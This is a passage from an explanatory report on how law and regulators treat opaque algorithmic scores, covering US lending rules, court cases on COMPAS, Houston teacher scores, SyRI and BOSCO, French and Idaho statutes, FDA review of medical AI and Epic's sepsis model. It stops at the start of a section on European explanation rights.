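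The rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic or intentionally use a neutral fact as a stand-in for one. The new commentary covers stand-ins "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming a group, as quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026).

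A test of intention is hard to apply to machine learning. Training may produce a model that predicts default from a combination of job history, shopping habits and address, and that combination may closely track race although nobody designed it to. The refusal letter would name only an ordinary factor such as job history. Even an applicant who found out that the combination was in effect a proxy for her race might be unable to show that anyone intended it.

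Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The first was filed in Washington in May 2026. Its plaintiffs include SolasAI, a company that helps lenders find and reduce discrimination in machine learning models. SolasAI has a commercial interest in the outcome, because the effects test gave lenders a reason to buy such services. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

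Other laws may still allow claims based on effects. Cooley mentions state lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. In July 2025, for example, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest after alleging that its AI model put Black and Hispanic applicants at risk of unfair refusals.

Colorado tried to extend the duty to give reasons beyond credit. Under a law it passed in 2024, a company that used AI as a substantial factor in refusing someone a job, a home, insurance or certain other important services would have to state the principal reasons. It would also have to let the person correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. Businesses objected to the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

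### What bank supervisors ask about models

Banks also answer to supervisors who care mainly about whether a bad model could lose the bank money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. It defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. Scorecards and boosted trees both meet this definition.

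Under SR 11-7, people who did not build the model should examine its theory and data, test its limits and compare its predictions with outcomes. They need enough knowledge to criticize it and enough authority to get it changed. The developers should document the model well enough for an outsider to understand how it works. This favours simple models, because a reviewer can examine a scorecard much faster than a thousand decision trees. But the guidance doesn't ban any type of model, and a bank can make up for complexity with more testing. A lender that isn't a bank may not be subject to it.

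The reviewer, unlike the applicant, can also run the model on any case she likes, so she can change the reference and see whether the reasons change. The notice rules don't require the bank to tell the applicant what the reviewer found.

A revised version, SR 26-2, followed in April 2026 and is explicitly non-binding. It does not cover generative AI, which includes LLMs, or agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its new definition of a model also leaves out some deterministic rule-based processes, which always give the same answer to the same facts. Regulators promised a separate request for information on AI.

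Suppose a bank asks an LLM to write a short list of rules for refusing loans, checks the list and then applies it without the LLM. The guidance would not cover the LLM, because it is generative AI, and might not cover the list, because its rules are fixed. If the LLM instead helped to build a scorecard with points estimated from past loans, the scorecard would probably count as a model. In either case the bank would have to give refused applicants its reasons, and it could take them directly from the rules or the points.

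## 2016–2025: court rulings and statutes on opaque scores in government decisions

A public body that jails, dismisses or investigates someone must respect the constitution or a human rights treaty as well as ordinary statutes. In the US, the main protection is due process, the rule that government may not take a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure. Since 2016, judges in several countries have ruled on whether a public body may rely on a score or program that the people affected cannot check.

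### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high-risk on all three of its ten-point scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the scores when he ruled out probation, and he imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

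Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether his scores were accurate. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court noted that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as his 12 previous arrests, so he could have pointed out a wrong answer. But he could not find out how much an arrest added to his score, or whether the program had added correctly.

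Because of the secrecy, the two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, which would have raised his score. The state believed it scored men and women the same way, then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Men reoffend more often on average, so ranking Loomis against other men would probably have lowered his score. The justices approved the use of gender because it made predictions more accurate, but they did not establish which account was right.

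They did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to impose. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and the judge must explain what else supports the sentence. Background reports must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. They must also mention studies suggesting that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. These warnings give a judge reason to distrust a score, but don't indicate how wrong it might be for the person in court.

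Loomis's sentence stood largely because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. His statement is weak evidence that the score had no effect, since people can't easily tell how a number they have already seen affected them.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. She also cited a study in which a model using only four facts about each offender did as well as COMPAS.

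The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The ruling did not require Northpointe to publish its formula or Wisconsin to look for a simpler tool, and the vendor emphasized in equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the state could continue to use COMPAS. (Equivant is Northpointe's later name.)

### Teacher scores in Houston

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by a score called EVAAS, which the software company SAS calculated from students' test results. SAS compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have affected it. Teachers with a result below −2 received the lowest of five ratings.

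Suppose a teacher's students make 4 points less progress than average. If the standard error is 1.9, her result is −4/1.9, or about −2.1, and she receives the lowest rating. If it is 2.1, her result is about −1.9 and she receives the next rating up. A small mistake in the data could therefore change her rating.

At first, the score made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and between 20% and 25% of them left in each of the next three school years. In 2014, nine teachers and their union sued.

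The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little teachers could do to check their scores. The school district gave each teacher a list of her students and a general account of the method. SAS, which calculated the scores, kept its code secret even from the school district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. The school district also would not promptly correct one teacher's score, because it would have had to pay SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

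The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court had found this unfair. The judge concluded that the teachers were in a similar position and let their due-process claim proceed. When a public body makes such decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

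The judge dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. He said the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district could therefore probably have kept a crude score if teachers had been able to verify it.

Northpointe and SAS were both protecting a trade secret, but the two courts reached different conclusions about how much the scores had mattered. The Wisconsin justices accepted that COMPAS had little or no influence on the sentence. The Texas judge did not believe a hearing officer could freely disregard the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher. Loomis could also check the answers about himself that were used to calculate his score, whereas a teacher's score depended on the results of students she had never taught.

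The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed in an October 2017 settlement to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel to advise on teacher appraisals and pay $237,000 in legal costs. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces the union's statement that, in practice, the district could no longer dismiss teachers over these scores because it had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. The teachers got rid of the score but did not get one they could understand in its place.

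### A Dutch fraud model and a Spanish benefits program

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined different agencies' records on people's work, taxes, housing, benefits and debts, and a risk model picked people to investigate. Four local authorities had used it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

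In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud. But it found that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the law did not make the system transparent or verifiable enough. The two sides disagreed about whether SyRI used self-learning methods, and the court could not settle this because the government had not disclosed the model. The government argued that people might change their behaviour if they knew how the model worked.

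The government's argument is stronger for facts that people can change, such as water use, than for fixed ones, such as past convictions. If a model treats low water use as a sign that nobody lives at an address, someone making a false claim can leave the taps running. The argument can also favour complex models, since a published points table would be easier to exploit than a published neural network.

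The government did not appeal, and it gave up SyRI. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a much simpler program that checks whether a household meets the legal conditions for a discount on its electricity bill. Configuration errors reportedly affected thousands of vulnerable people. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, asked the responsible ministry for the program's technical documents and source code. The ministry refused to release the code, partly on intellectual property grounds. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called this excuse unacceptable for a program that decides on people's rights.

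Civio lost in the lower courts but won in Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, whose *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) ordered the ministry to provide the code. Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* interprets the ruling as meaning that the state cannot use intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny. The court's own summary more narrowly describes a weighing of interests under Spain's transparency law, so another agency might still withhold code if disclosure would do more harm.

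### Secrecy and complexity

A person may be unable to check a decision because the calculation is secret, because it is too complex or because she lacks the data. The four systems differed in which of these obstacles they presented:

| System | Secret when the case began? | Too complex to follow? | What would someone need to check one result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Yes | Probably not, according to Rudin | The formula and the person's answers |
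| EVAAS | Yes | Yes, for most people | The code and the test records of many other students |
| SyRI | Yes | Outsiders couldn't tell | The model and the combined records |
| BOSCO | Yes | No | The code, the legal conditions and the household's records |

The law states who qualifies for the electricity discount, so anyone who has BOSCO's code can check it against the law. Suppose the law gives the discount to every family with three children, but the program refuses any family whose income record is missing. A parent who knows the law can tell that she was wrongly refused. Someone with the code can also find the faulty line and work out who else it affects.

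Publishing the EVAAS code would have helped the teachers less. An expert could have tested the method, but a teacher would still have needed other students' results to check her own score, and schools have good reason to keep those results private. Even a simple formula would have this problem if it ranked teachers against one another.

After an agency has bought a secret system, a court can order disclosure or forbid the system's use, but it cannot make a complex model simple. A simple model has to be chosen at the design stage, and none of these rulings required an agency to choose one.

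### France's limit on algorithms that change their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament allowed public bodies to make certain individual decisions entirely by algorithm. Senators challenged the law, arguing that a self-learning algorithm could change its own rules, so officials would no longer know what rules they were applying. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC but set conditions for its use.

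Algorithms "capable of revising by themselves the rules they apply" may not be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision "without the control and validation" of the controller, the body responsible for the processing. This condition comes closest to restricting the form of the model.

A city that uses a model to allocate nursery places breaks the rule if the model retrains itself every night and immediately applies the new version. The city may comply if an official approves each version first, although the decision does not define how thorough that approval must be. Boosted trees that the city trains once and then freezes never change their own rules, however hard they are to read, and neither does a large language model with fixed weights. This part of the decision is therefore more like the approval of a fixed version of a slot machine's software than a requirement for an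 interpretable model.

The controller must also understand the processing and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the algorithm applied to her. This condition is harder for a black box to meet. French administrative rules also entitle her to learn, on request, which factors the program used and, where relevant, how it weighted them in her case. A city could read the factors and weights off a points table, but for a model with a thousand trees it would need a post-hoc explanation, and someone would have to decide whether an average effect is detailed enough.

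The ruling also bars an agency from basing a decision on an algorithm alone if the agency cannot disclose how it works without revealing a protected secret. As in Houston, the vendor can keep its secret, but the agency loses the right to rely on the algorithm in this way. The person affected must also be able to appeal to officials, who may not rely on the algorithm alone when they reconsider her case.

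The 2018 conditions apply only if an algorithm is the sole basis of a decision. Many French universities use algorithms to help rank applicants, but admissions boards make the final decisions, so the conditions did not apply, even if a board followed the algorithm's ranking closely. The law also restricted who could see these algorithms. The national students' union challenged that restriction in the case discussed in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020). The court upheld the restriction on condition that each university publish its criteria after admissions closed and state how far it had used an algorithm. Universities did not have to publish their code.

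### Idaho's law on bail scores

Idaho passed a law in 2019 requiring transparency for tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* described the law as the first of its kind in the US.

*Pretrial risk assessment tools*, a statute published on FindLaw, requires all such tools to be "transparent". Everything the builder used to create or validate a tool, including the data, must be "open to public inspection, auditing, and testing". If a court has considered a score, the defendant may review "all calculations and data" behind it. Neither the builder nor the user may invoke trade secrets to keep the public material out of a court case.

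Under such a law, Loomis would have had much more information for challenging his score, but only at a bail hearing, since it does not cover sentencing. It also doesn't limit a model's complexity, so a company could comply with a thousand boosted trees if it published the trees, the training data and the test results.

As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019) would have barred public bodies from using a tool until someone had shown it to be free of bias against any legally protected group. Legislators dropped this condition, and the final law lets outsiders test a tool for bias but does not require it to pass. KTVB, a Boise television station, reported that the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho supported the bill even though its policy director testified that such tools "cannot avoid racial bias".

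Idaho's courts later settled on two readable tools. Bannock County says it adopted one of them, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in 2023 after a county official looked at alternatives from Virginia, Colorado and Idaho. The Idaho Supreme Court's order *In Re* (2024) allowed courts, from January 2025, to consider only tools the justices had approved. They approved the PSA and Virginia's pretrial tool, on condition that each is validated locally within five years and every five years after that.

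Both are short points tables. The PSA has separate scores for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The score for missing court uses these points:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any previous conviction | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | none 0, one 2, two or more 4 |
| Any missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

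The total is then converted to a scale from 1 to 6. A man with a previous conviction who missed one court date last year has three points, which put him at 4 on the scale. If his lawyer proves that the court recorded the missed date by mistake, he has one point and drops to 2. The lawyer can work this out in the courtroom without an expert.

The law may not have caused this apparent success. The developers of both tools had published the points before 2019, and other states were already using them. The Idaho justices gave national validation and best practice as their reasons for the choice and did not mention the 2019 law. The law would still have made it hard for a company with a secret formula to compete, so it may have narrowed the options before the justices considered them.

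### How public bodies complied

In these cases, public bodies usually found it easier to stop using a score, or to make it one factor among several, than to replace it with a readable one. Houston could return to human appraisals, and the Dutch government to ordinary investigations. Wisconsin's judges could keep using COMPAS as long as they gave other reasons for the sentence. A lender that refuses credit must give reasons even if a loan officer makes the decision, so it cannot avoid that duty by dropping a score or adding other factors.

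Treating a score as advice may change little in practice. A judge who sees "high risk" in a report can give other reasons for a sentence he would not have imposed without the score, and neither the defendant nor an appeals court can easily tell. The Texas judge discounted the district's claim that the score was only one factor, but he had evidence in the form of written targets and dismissal letters, and most defendants have nothing similar.

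These few cases don't show how public bodies behave in general. Each reached a court because somebody knew about the system and had the money or support to sue. Agencies may have quietly avoided opaque tools after reading the rulings, or kept using tools that nobody has challenged.

Publishing code also does not guarantee that outsiders can use it. In 2016, the French tax authority released the program that calculates income tax. It had written the program in its own programming language and withheld some parts, so outsiders could read many of the rules but could not run the whole calculation. Computer scientists later built software that could run it, with help from the authority. They also needed test cases with known answers to confirm that their software calculated the tax correctly.

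## 2016–2026: US medical software, reviewed by test results, with an exemption for advice that doctors can check

Medical software in the US normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate-risk and high-risk devices before companies may sell them. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts software from this regulation if it advises doctors and, among other conditions, is meant to let them check the basis of its advice. Unlike a rejected loan applicant or a defendant, a doctor has the training to question a recommendation and can ignore it.

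### What FDA requires of a device

Makers of AI devices mostly use a route called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). They must show that their product is substantially equivalent in purpose, technology and test performance to one already on the market. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can take the De Novo route, while high-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

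FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Radiology accounts for 1,230, largely because neural networks are good at analysing images. Few of those products could have reached the market if FDA had required readable models.

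For example, FDA judged IDx-DR by its test results when it authorized the software in April 2018. A clinic worker photographs the backs of a diabetic patient's eyes, and neural networks search the images for damage. The software then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the images. In the study FDA relied on, which covered 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, the software detected 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. At those rates, a clinic with 1,000 diabetic patients, 100 of them with the disease, would find about 87 of the 100 and send about 95 people to a specialist unnecessarily.

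The FDA also set conditions for later products of the same type. Their makers must describe the algorithms to the agency, analyse what could go wrong, report accuracy in patients and test whether clinic staff can use the product properly. The conditions do not require anyone to be able to follow the calculation from photograph to result.

Other devices often have less evidence behind them than IDx-DR did. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported on a study of the 903 AI devices that FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the company stated that it had done no clinical performance study. Many of the public summaries also omit the kind of model the device uses, so a doctor may not be able to learn how a product works or how well it did on patients.

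As with slot machines and aircraft software, the FDA's decision covers only the version it reviewed. But in 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. For example, a company could plan to retrain its model on images from a new brand of scanner, and describe the tests the new version must pass. It could then make that change without applying again.

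No device on the list in September 2026 used generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it might review such devices. Its discussion paper suggests assessing them somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, because nobody can test every question a user might ask. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The company would first test the device's medical knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then show that it works under real or realistic conditions. The second stage could be anything from a test on old patient records to a randomized trial. FDA's paper is not policy, but its approach would again judge a system by its performance rather than by whether anyone can interpret it.

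### The exemption for advice that doctors can check

Decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
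4. Its purpose includes letting her "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion excludes some very simple software. FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. A rule that warned a doctor after three falling readings in a row would be easy to read, but the software would still be a device because it analyzes a pattern. Software that advises patients does not qualify for the exemption either, even if it explains its advice clearly.

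The guidance is not binding, but it lists what FDA thinks a developer should provide to meet the fourth criterion. The software or its labelling should state its purpose, intended users and intended patients, list the medical information it needs, and explain why that information is relevant. The developer should describe in plain language the general approach behind the advice, the data it used and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data.

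One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the published guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and notes any missing information. A doctor can open the guidelines and check the advice without knowing how the program works.

In another example, software that suggests what to do after a routine mammogram does not qualify for the exemption. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The doctor has enough time and training to assess its advice, but the developer does not adequately disclose which facts the software takes from the record, and does not identify the key variables behind each recommendation. The developer also gives too little detail about the data, including whether it kept the training cases separate from the test cases.

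The developer could correct all three omissions without changing the model. If the model consisted of boosted trees, the developer could list the inputs, describe the data and use Shapley values to identify the key variables. FDA says its expectations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary".

The word "basis" has two meanings here. For the kidney software, the basis is a published guideline, which the doctor can compare with the advice. For software that estimates a 12% risk of a heart attack, the basis is the facts used and how accurate the estimates were in a study. The doctor can learn both, but she can't tell from the patient's record whether 12% is right. She could repeat the calculation if the software used a points table, but she would have to trust it if the software used boosted trees and listed the key variables.

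### Advice that a doctor has no time to check

The FDA believes software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software did not prompt her.

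Whether the FDA exempts software depends more on how urgent the decision is than on how simple the model is. One test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives a point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. A nurse can add up the points in her head. But software that analyses a patient's information and raises an alarm for sepsis is a device under the FDA's guidance, which makes no exception for simple rules.

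| Software | Can a doctor follow the calculation? | Likely treatment under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a kidney patient's record to published guidelines | Yes | Exempt, with adequate labelling |
| Adds up three sepsis points and sounds an alarm | Yes | Device |
| Uses a points table to estimate long-term heart risk | Yes | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, if the labelling is adequate |
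| Uses boosted trees to estimate the same risk from the same facts | No | Probably the same as the points table |
| Estimates the risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Either | Device |
| Uses a neural network to read X-rays | No | Device |

The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 aerospace paper. Another firm, Covington, notes that FDA has not defined "time-critical". FDA's examples leave a wide gap between a prediction for the next 24 hours, which makes the software a device, and one for 90 days after a lung transplant, which FDA does not intend to regulate.

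### Readable models or better labels?

FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes it as much narrower than the agency's 2019 draft. Developers were supposed to summarize the "logic or methods" behind the advice, according to Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), an unofficial transcript of the 2022 document. In the 2026 version, FDA calls for a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods, and warns developers against giving doctors too much information.

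Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, conclude that FDA now expects less detailed disclosure, which they call welcome for companies with complex algorithms or trade secrets. Developers whose software uses a points table gain little, because they could already explain its logic in a paragraph.

The 2022 guidance, however, had not consistently favoured readable models. It treated a risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which failed the third criterion, so the software counted as a device even if it displayed its whole points table. Software that gave only one recommendation also failed, so developers had a reason to list several options even when only one was medically appropriate. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules in such cases if the software meets the other criteria.

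This is evidence that developers had to think about the form of the output, but not that any of them chose a simpler model. Evidence of that would be hard to find, because a company can decide for itself that its software is exempt without telling FDA. There is no public register of exempt software to compare with the list of 1,614 devices.

A developer has a strong reason to seek the exemption, which avoids the cost of an application and later duties such as reporting injuries. It can probably qualify most cheaply by choosing a less urgent use, avoiding images and writing better labels. Simplifying the model might make the labels easier to write, but FDA does not require it.

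The same problem is harder to solve for chatbots that advise doctors. Covington points out that FDA has not explained how such products could meet the four criteria. A chatbot that cites a guideline gives the doctor something to check, but the citation does not show how the chatbot arrived at its advice or what else in the record it overlooked. The chatbot may also answer questions its developer never intended it to answer. In 2025 Weissman and colleagues found that two popular LLMs readily gave the kind of advice for which FDA regulates software as a device.

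### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, gave hospitals a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it without FDA review. It was a logistic regression, the type of model that lenders turn into scorecards, and its calculation was far simpler than a neural network's. But Epic treated it as proprietary, and outside researchers had published little about how well it worked.

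Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. With the alarm set at a level within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases, and only about one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. It scored 0.63 on a measure of how well it ranked patients by risk, where guessing scores 0.50. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The alarm also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not already received timely antibiotics.

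One problem was visible in the list of inputs. The model used orders for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to investigate or treat a possible infection. On those predictions, the model did about as well as guessing. A doctor who had seen the inputs might have spotted the problem without statistics, but would have needed a test like Kamran's to know how much it mattered.

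Epic disputed the 2021 result, partly because hospitals could adjust the alarm to their own patients. In 2022, according to the health news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely used definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own records before using it. Local training may improve accuracy, but it also gives each hospital a different version of the model, so a test at one hospital is weaker evidence of its accuracy at others.

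A weak model can still be useful if it changes what staff do. Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to normal care or to care in which Epic's alarm also alerted a pharmacist. Patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours in the alarm group, compared with 3.0 hours under normal care. The trial tested the alarm and the pharmacist together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model's predictions.

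Since September 2022, FDA guidance has treated sepsis alarms as devices. In April 2024, the agency authorized one made by Prenosis through the De Novo route. Prenosis submitted evidence of the tool's performance, as makers of imaging software do.

### Source information in electronic records

Another federal office tried to give hospitals more information about models like Epic's. In December 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which certifies electronic record systems, issued a rule requiring developers of certified systems to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied, starting in January 2025. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, input data, measures of accuracy and fairness, any outside validation and the schedule for updates.

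Under this rule, Epic would have had to disclose that its model used antibiotic orders, and hospitals could have seen whether anyone outside the company had tested it. But the rule did not set a minimum accuracy or restrict the type of model. A developer could comply by reporting a poor result, or by reporting that nobody had done an outside test.

The rule covered models that learn relationships from data, so a logistic regression needed the same disclosure as a neural network. A simple model's only advantage was that its developer could describe it more easily. In December 2025 the office proposed to remove these disclosures as part of a broader plan to cut its certification requirements. Without the disclosure requirement, hospitals would have to negotiate for the information, and small hospitals have little bargaining power with a supplier like Epic.

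### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

The fourth criterion assumes that doctors who can review the basis of advice will notice when it is wrong. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with a prediction from an AI model. The researchers biased some of these predictions, for example by making the model diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

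Half the participants also saw an explanation, a coloured overlay on the X-ray that marked the areas the model had relied on. The overlay for a biased prediction could highlight areas that had little to do with the disease, which should have made a careful reader suspicious.

| What participants saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Normal AI prediction | +2.9 percentage points |
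| Normal prediction and explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased prediction and explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that participants lost to the biased predictions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The participants faced no emergency, so automation bias was a serious problem even in the unhurried conditions where FDA's exemption relies on doctors to check the advice. However, the study used written cases, and a doctor at the bedside could examine the patient or order another test.

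Explanations can also lead doctors to worse decisions. In 2021 Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine learning system. Correct recommendations did not clearly improve the clinicians' choices, and wrong ones with a short, easily understood explanation made their choices significantly worse. An explanation that mentions a patient's real symptoms may sound convincing even if the conclusion does not follow from them.

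Neither experiment gave clinicians a model they could read in full. The closest evidence comes from outside medicine. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. People who could see the formula were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at noticing when its estimate for an unusual apartment was badly wrong. The researchers suggested that the extra detail had distracted them. Doctors might do better, because they know more about patients than most people know about apartment prices, but a readable model does not guarantee that its users will catch its errors.

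These experiments tested people making one decision after another. An expert who spends a week reading a model before a hospital installs it has a different task, and none of the results show that she would fail at it.

### The case for testing over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI mainly by careful tests of its accuracy and effects. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium stabilizes mood. They use both because patients who take them do better. Medical theories are also often incomplete or wrong, so an explanation that agrees with current theory is weak evidence that a treatment works.

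For example, doctors in the 1980s knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they gave these patients drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The reasoning was easy to understand and persuaded many doctors, and only a trial revealed that the drugs were killing patients. The trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, and 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking the placebo.

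Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in 2021 that post-hoc explanations may not be faithful to the model, so a doctor may feel that she understands it when she does not. They concluded that regulators such as the FDA should put more weight on clinical trials than on explanations. Rudin also distrusts post-hoc explanations, but she recommends using interpretable models.

One weakness of tests is that they cover only the places and patients included in them. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. One network, trained on images from two hospital systems, scored 0.931 on new images from the same systems but only 0.815 at a third. The network could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so the hospital system was a good predictor of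 the disease. Ranking those images by hospital system alone would have scored 0.861.

Supporters of testing can fairly reply that a test at a third hospital exposed the problem. A doctor reading the network's millions of weights would have found nothing. By that reasoning, software should be tested in more places and should continue to be checked after installation, which is more than many 510(k) submissions contain.

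Even a model that has passed such tests can fail when its patients change. In the spring of 2020, Covid-19 filled hospitals with people who had fevers and trouble breathing. At 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who set off Epic's sepsis alarm each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan switched it off. No earlier test could have included Covid patients. But if a developer had disclosed that its model gave points for fever and fast breathing, anyone who saw the points could have predicted the false alarms before the first Covid patient arrived.

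## 2018–2026: European rights to explanation and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, covers automated decisions in every sector, whereas US law has separate rules for lending, insurance and medical software. People refused a loan, a job or a phone contract can all invoke the GDPR, but until 2025 lawyers disagreed about whether it entitled them to an explanation.

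### A right that the articles do not name

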